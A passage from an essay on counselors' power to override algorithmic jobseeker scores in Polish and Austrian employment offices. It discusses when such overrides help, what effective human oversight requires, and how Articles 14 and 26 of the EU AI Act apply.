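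An overall override rate would not show whether counselors raise natives' scores more often than migrants'. Suppose an employment office has 500 natives and 500 migrants with equally doubtful low scores. If counselors raise the scores of 25 natives and five migrants, the office reports an override rate of 3 per cent. Even if every override was right, the migrants are worse off relative to the natives than if counselors had changed no scores.

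Green argues more generally, from research on courts, police and other settings, that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides typically make decisions worse. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

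Green's conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases, in which workers decided which reports to investigate. Giving workers an algorithm's score in real time reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent. Workers investigated more of the children at greater risk, but they did not follow the score mechanically. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, in both efficiency and equity, but this estimate is a counterfactual calculation because the trial had no fully automated group.

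*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) supports the same conclusion. It examines decisions made with a child-welfare screening tool when some of its scores were wrong, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the wrong ones.

Good overrides may be easier to make in child protection than in an employment office. An employment counselor often has little opportunity to learn from her mistakes, because she may never hear what became of a jobseeker who left the register. Behncke and colleagues mention this as one reason counselors find it hard to predict the effects of programmes. Even a counselor with 20 years of experience may have had very little feedback on her judgments.

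### What a real final say requires

An override improves a jobseeker's help only if several things happen in turn. The counselor must know something that casts doubt on the score, have time to consider it, be allowed to change the result and be willing to do so. The change must then affect what the office offers. If each step succeeds in 80 per cent of the cases that reach it, the override helps in

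0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33,

or about a third of the cases in which it should. If one step almost always fails, improving the other four makes little difference. More training, for example, does not help if the budget is empty.

#### Independent information

A counselor who sees only the data behind the score can check the calculation but has little basis for a different opinion. In the earlier example, the counselor also knew of a firm that would hire the bookkeeper after a payroll course. Some knowledge of the tool also helps the counselor see whether the score already accounts for a fact.

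Explanations can provide some of that knowledge. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained the AMS algorithm to 30 people through text, conversation or an interactive display. Afterwards participants could discuss whether the system was fair, some in much more detail than others. The study did not test whether they could spot a wrong classification. Green cites other research in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

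The main objection is that what counselors know about their clients may not improve their decisions. Behncke and colleagues cite two earlier Swiss studies in which counselors did no better at choosing programmes than random allocation would have done. But those studies examined all the counselors' choices, not just those where a counselor had a specific reason to disagree with a model. A promised job is much better evidence than an impression that somebody is motivated, and an office could require evidence of that kind for an override.

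#### Time

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on a computer's advice. But more time for reviewing profiles leaves less for helping people find jobs. Ten extra minutes for each of 1,000 jobseekers add up to about 167 hours. If counselors corrected 50 more errors in that time, each correction would take more than three hours. An office could use fewer hours by giving extra time only to jobseekers near a threshold or with incomplete records. It could also test whether more time is worth the money. In 2015 an AMS regional office took part in a randomised trial that reduced counselors' caseloads for some clients, and a similar trial could have measured the effect on overrides.

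#### Authority

The counselor needs permission to change the result, and her manager must respect it. This is the condition that laws usually address, and both Poland and Austria met it on paper.

The power to override can also bring back favouritism. A counselor may use it to help clients she likes, those who argue most persuasively or those who will improve the office's figures. Even a fair-minded counselor may have aims that parliament did not choose. In a Swiss survey, about 40 per cent of counselors said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation. About 35 per cent named lasting reintegration into work, and only 25 per cent named rapid reintegration, which Swiss law heavily favoured.

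This is a good argument for limiting the reasons a counselor may use to override the score. It doesn't justify making the score binding, because the score's designers may have had their own views about who deserves help, as the Polish points for motivation show. An office can forbid overrides based on sympathy and still allow those based on a job offer, an illness or an error in the record.

#### A low cost of disagreeing

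A counselor who must write a justification, annoy her manager and risk an inspection to override a profile will do so only for the worst errors. Her power may still be real in those cases, but it does little to correct less serious errors.

Counselors should still have to explain their overrides, however, because otherwise they could act on prejudice without anyone noticing. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff chose search terms and shortlisted candidates without recording their reasons. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at about 79 per cent of the reference group's rate. Galdón-Clavell could not attribute this gap to staff alone because the software supplier did not disclose how its search worked, and the lack of recorded reasons made the cause harder to find.

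*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions to others. An office could ask counselors to briefly explain their decisions in a random sample of cases, including both profiles they changed and profiles they accepted. Counselors would then have less incentive to agree with the profile, and reviewers could still check the explanations for prejudice.

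Behncke and colleagues suggest paying counselors a bonus for following the tool during a pilot. This would help researchers find out whether the recommendations work, which they can only do if counselors follow them. But it would make the agreement rate useless as evidence of what counselors think.

#### An effect on the help given

If an override changes a jobseeker's label but not the help they get, the counselor's final say makes no practical difference. If places are limited, an override that gets one jobseeker onto a course may take the place from another. The counselor knows her own client and can see how much the course would help, but she does not know the person who loses the place, who may have a less persuasive counselor. Following the score also leaves some people without a place, so this is not a reason to follow it every time. But to judge overrides, an office has to look at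 what happened to the people who may have lost places as well as those who benefited.

Researchers could study the wider effect by comparing counselors who often override a score with those who seldom do, as long as their clients are similar. Some Austrian employment offices assign jobseekers to counselors by month of birth, which makes it unlikely that some counselors simply have easier clients. Ziegler (2025) uses this arrangement in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, and researchers could use it to study overrides too. They would still have to allow for places that one counselor's clients gain at the expense of another's.

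A counselor who meets all five conditions can correct the score, but she might still decide badly, as the one who changed profiles at random did. An office can tell whether she actually corrects the score only by comparing her decisions with independent reviews or later outcomes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

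- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover authority and knowledge of the tool fairly well. They do not expressly mention time for each case, the burden of disagreeing or how an override affects the help given. One could argue that "support" includes enough time.

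The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Galdón-Clavell reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for systems such as those used in employment to 2 December 2027.

The Polish questionnaire would probably not have counted as an AI system under the act. By the act's definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce results such as predictions or recommendations, and the act's recitals exclude software that only applies rules set by people. Polish officials set the points for each answer, and the software added them up.

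AMAS is a harder case. Schmude and colleagues describe it as a model trained on several years of jobseekers' data, which fits the definition well. But the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition. AMAS used logistic regression, so the AMS could have argued that the act did not apply.

Even if AMAS counted as an AI system, the act's high-risk rules would apply only if it also fell under one of the uses the act lists. The entry on employment mainly covers recruitment and managing workers. Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. This seems closer to what AMAS did, although the AMS might have argued that a training course is not an essential service. The act exempts some listed systems that do not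 materially influence decisions, but not if they profile people. The counselor's final say would therefore not have exempted AMAS from the high-risk rules, although it could keep the system outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Green would require more than Article 14 does. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency publish evidence that human oversight works and wait for public review and approval. His proposal could apply to any government algorithm, including a points system like Poland's, whereas Article 14 applies only if the software meets the act's definition of AI.
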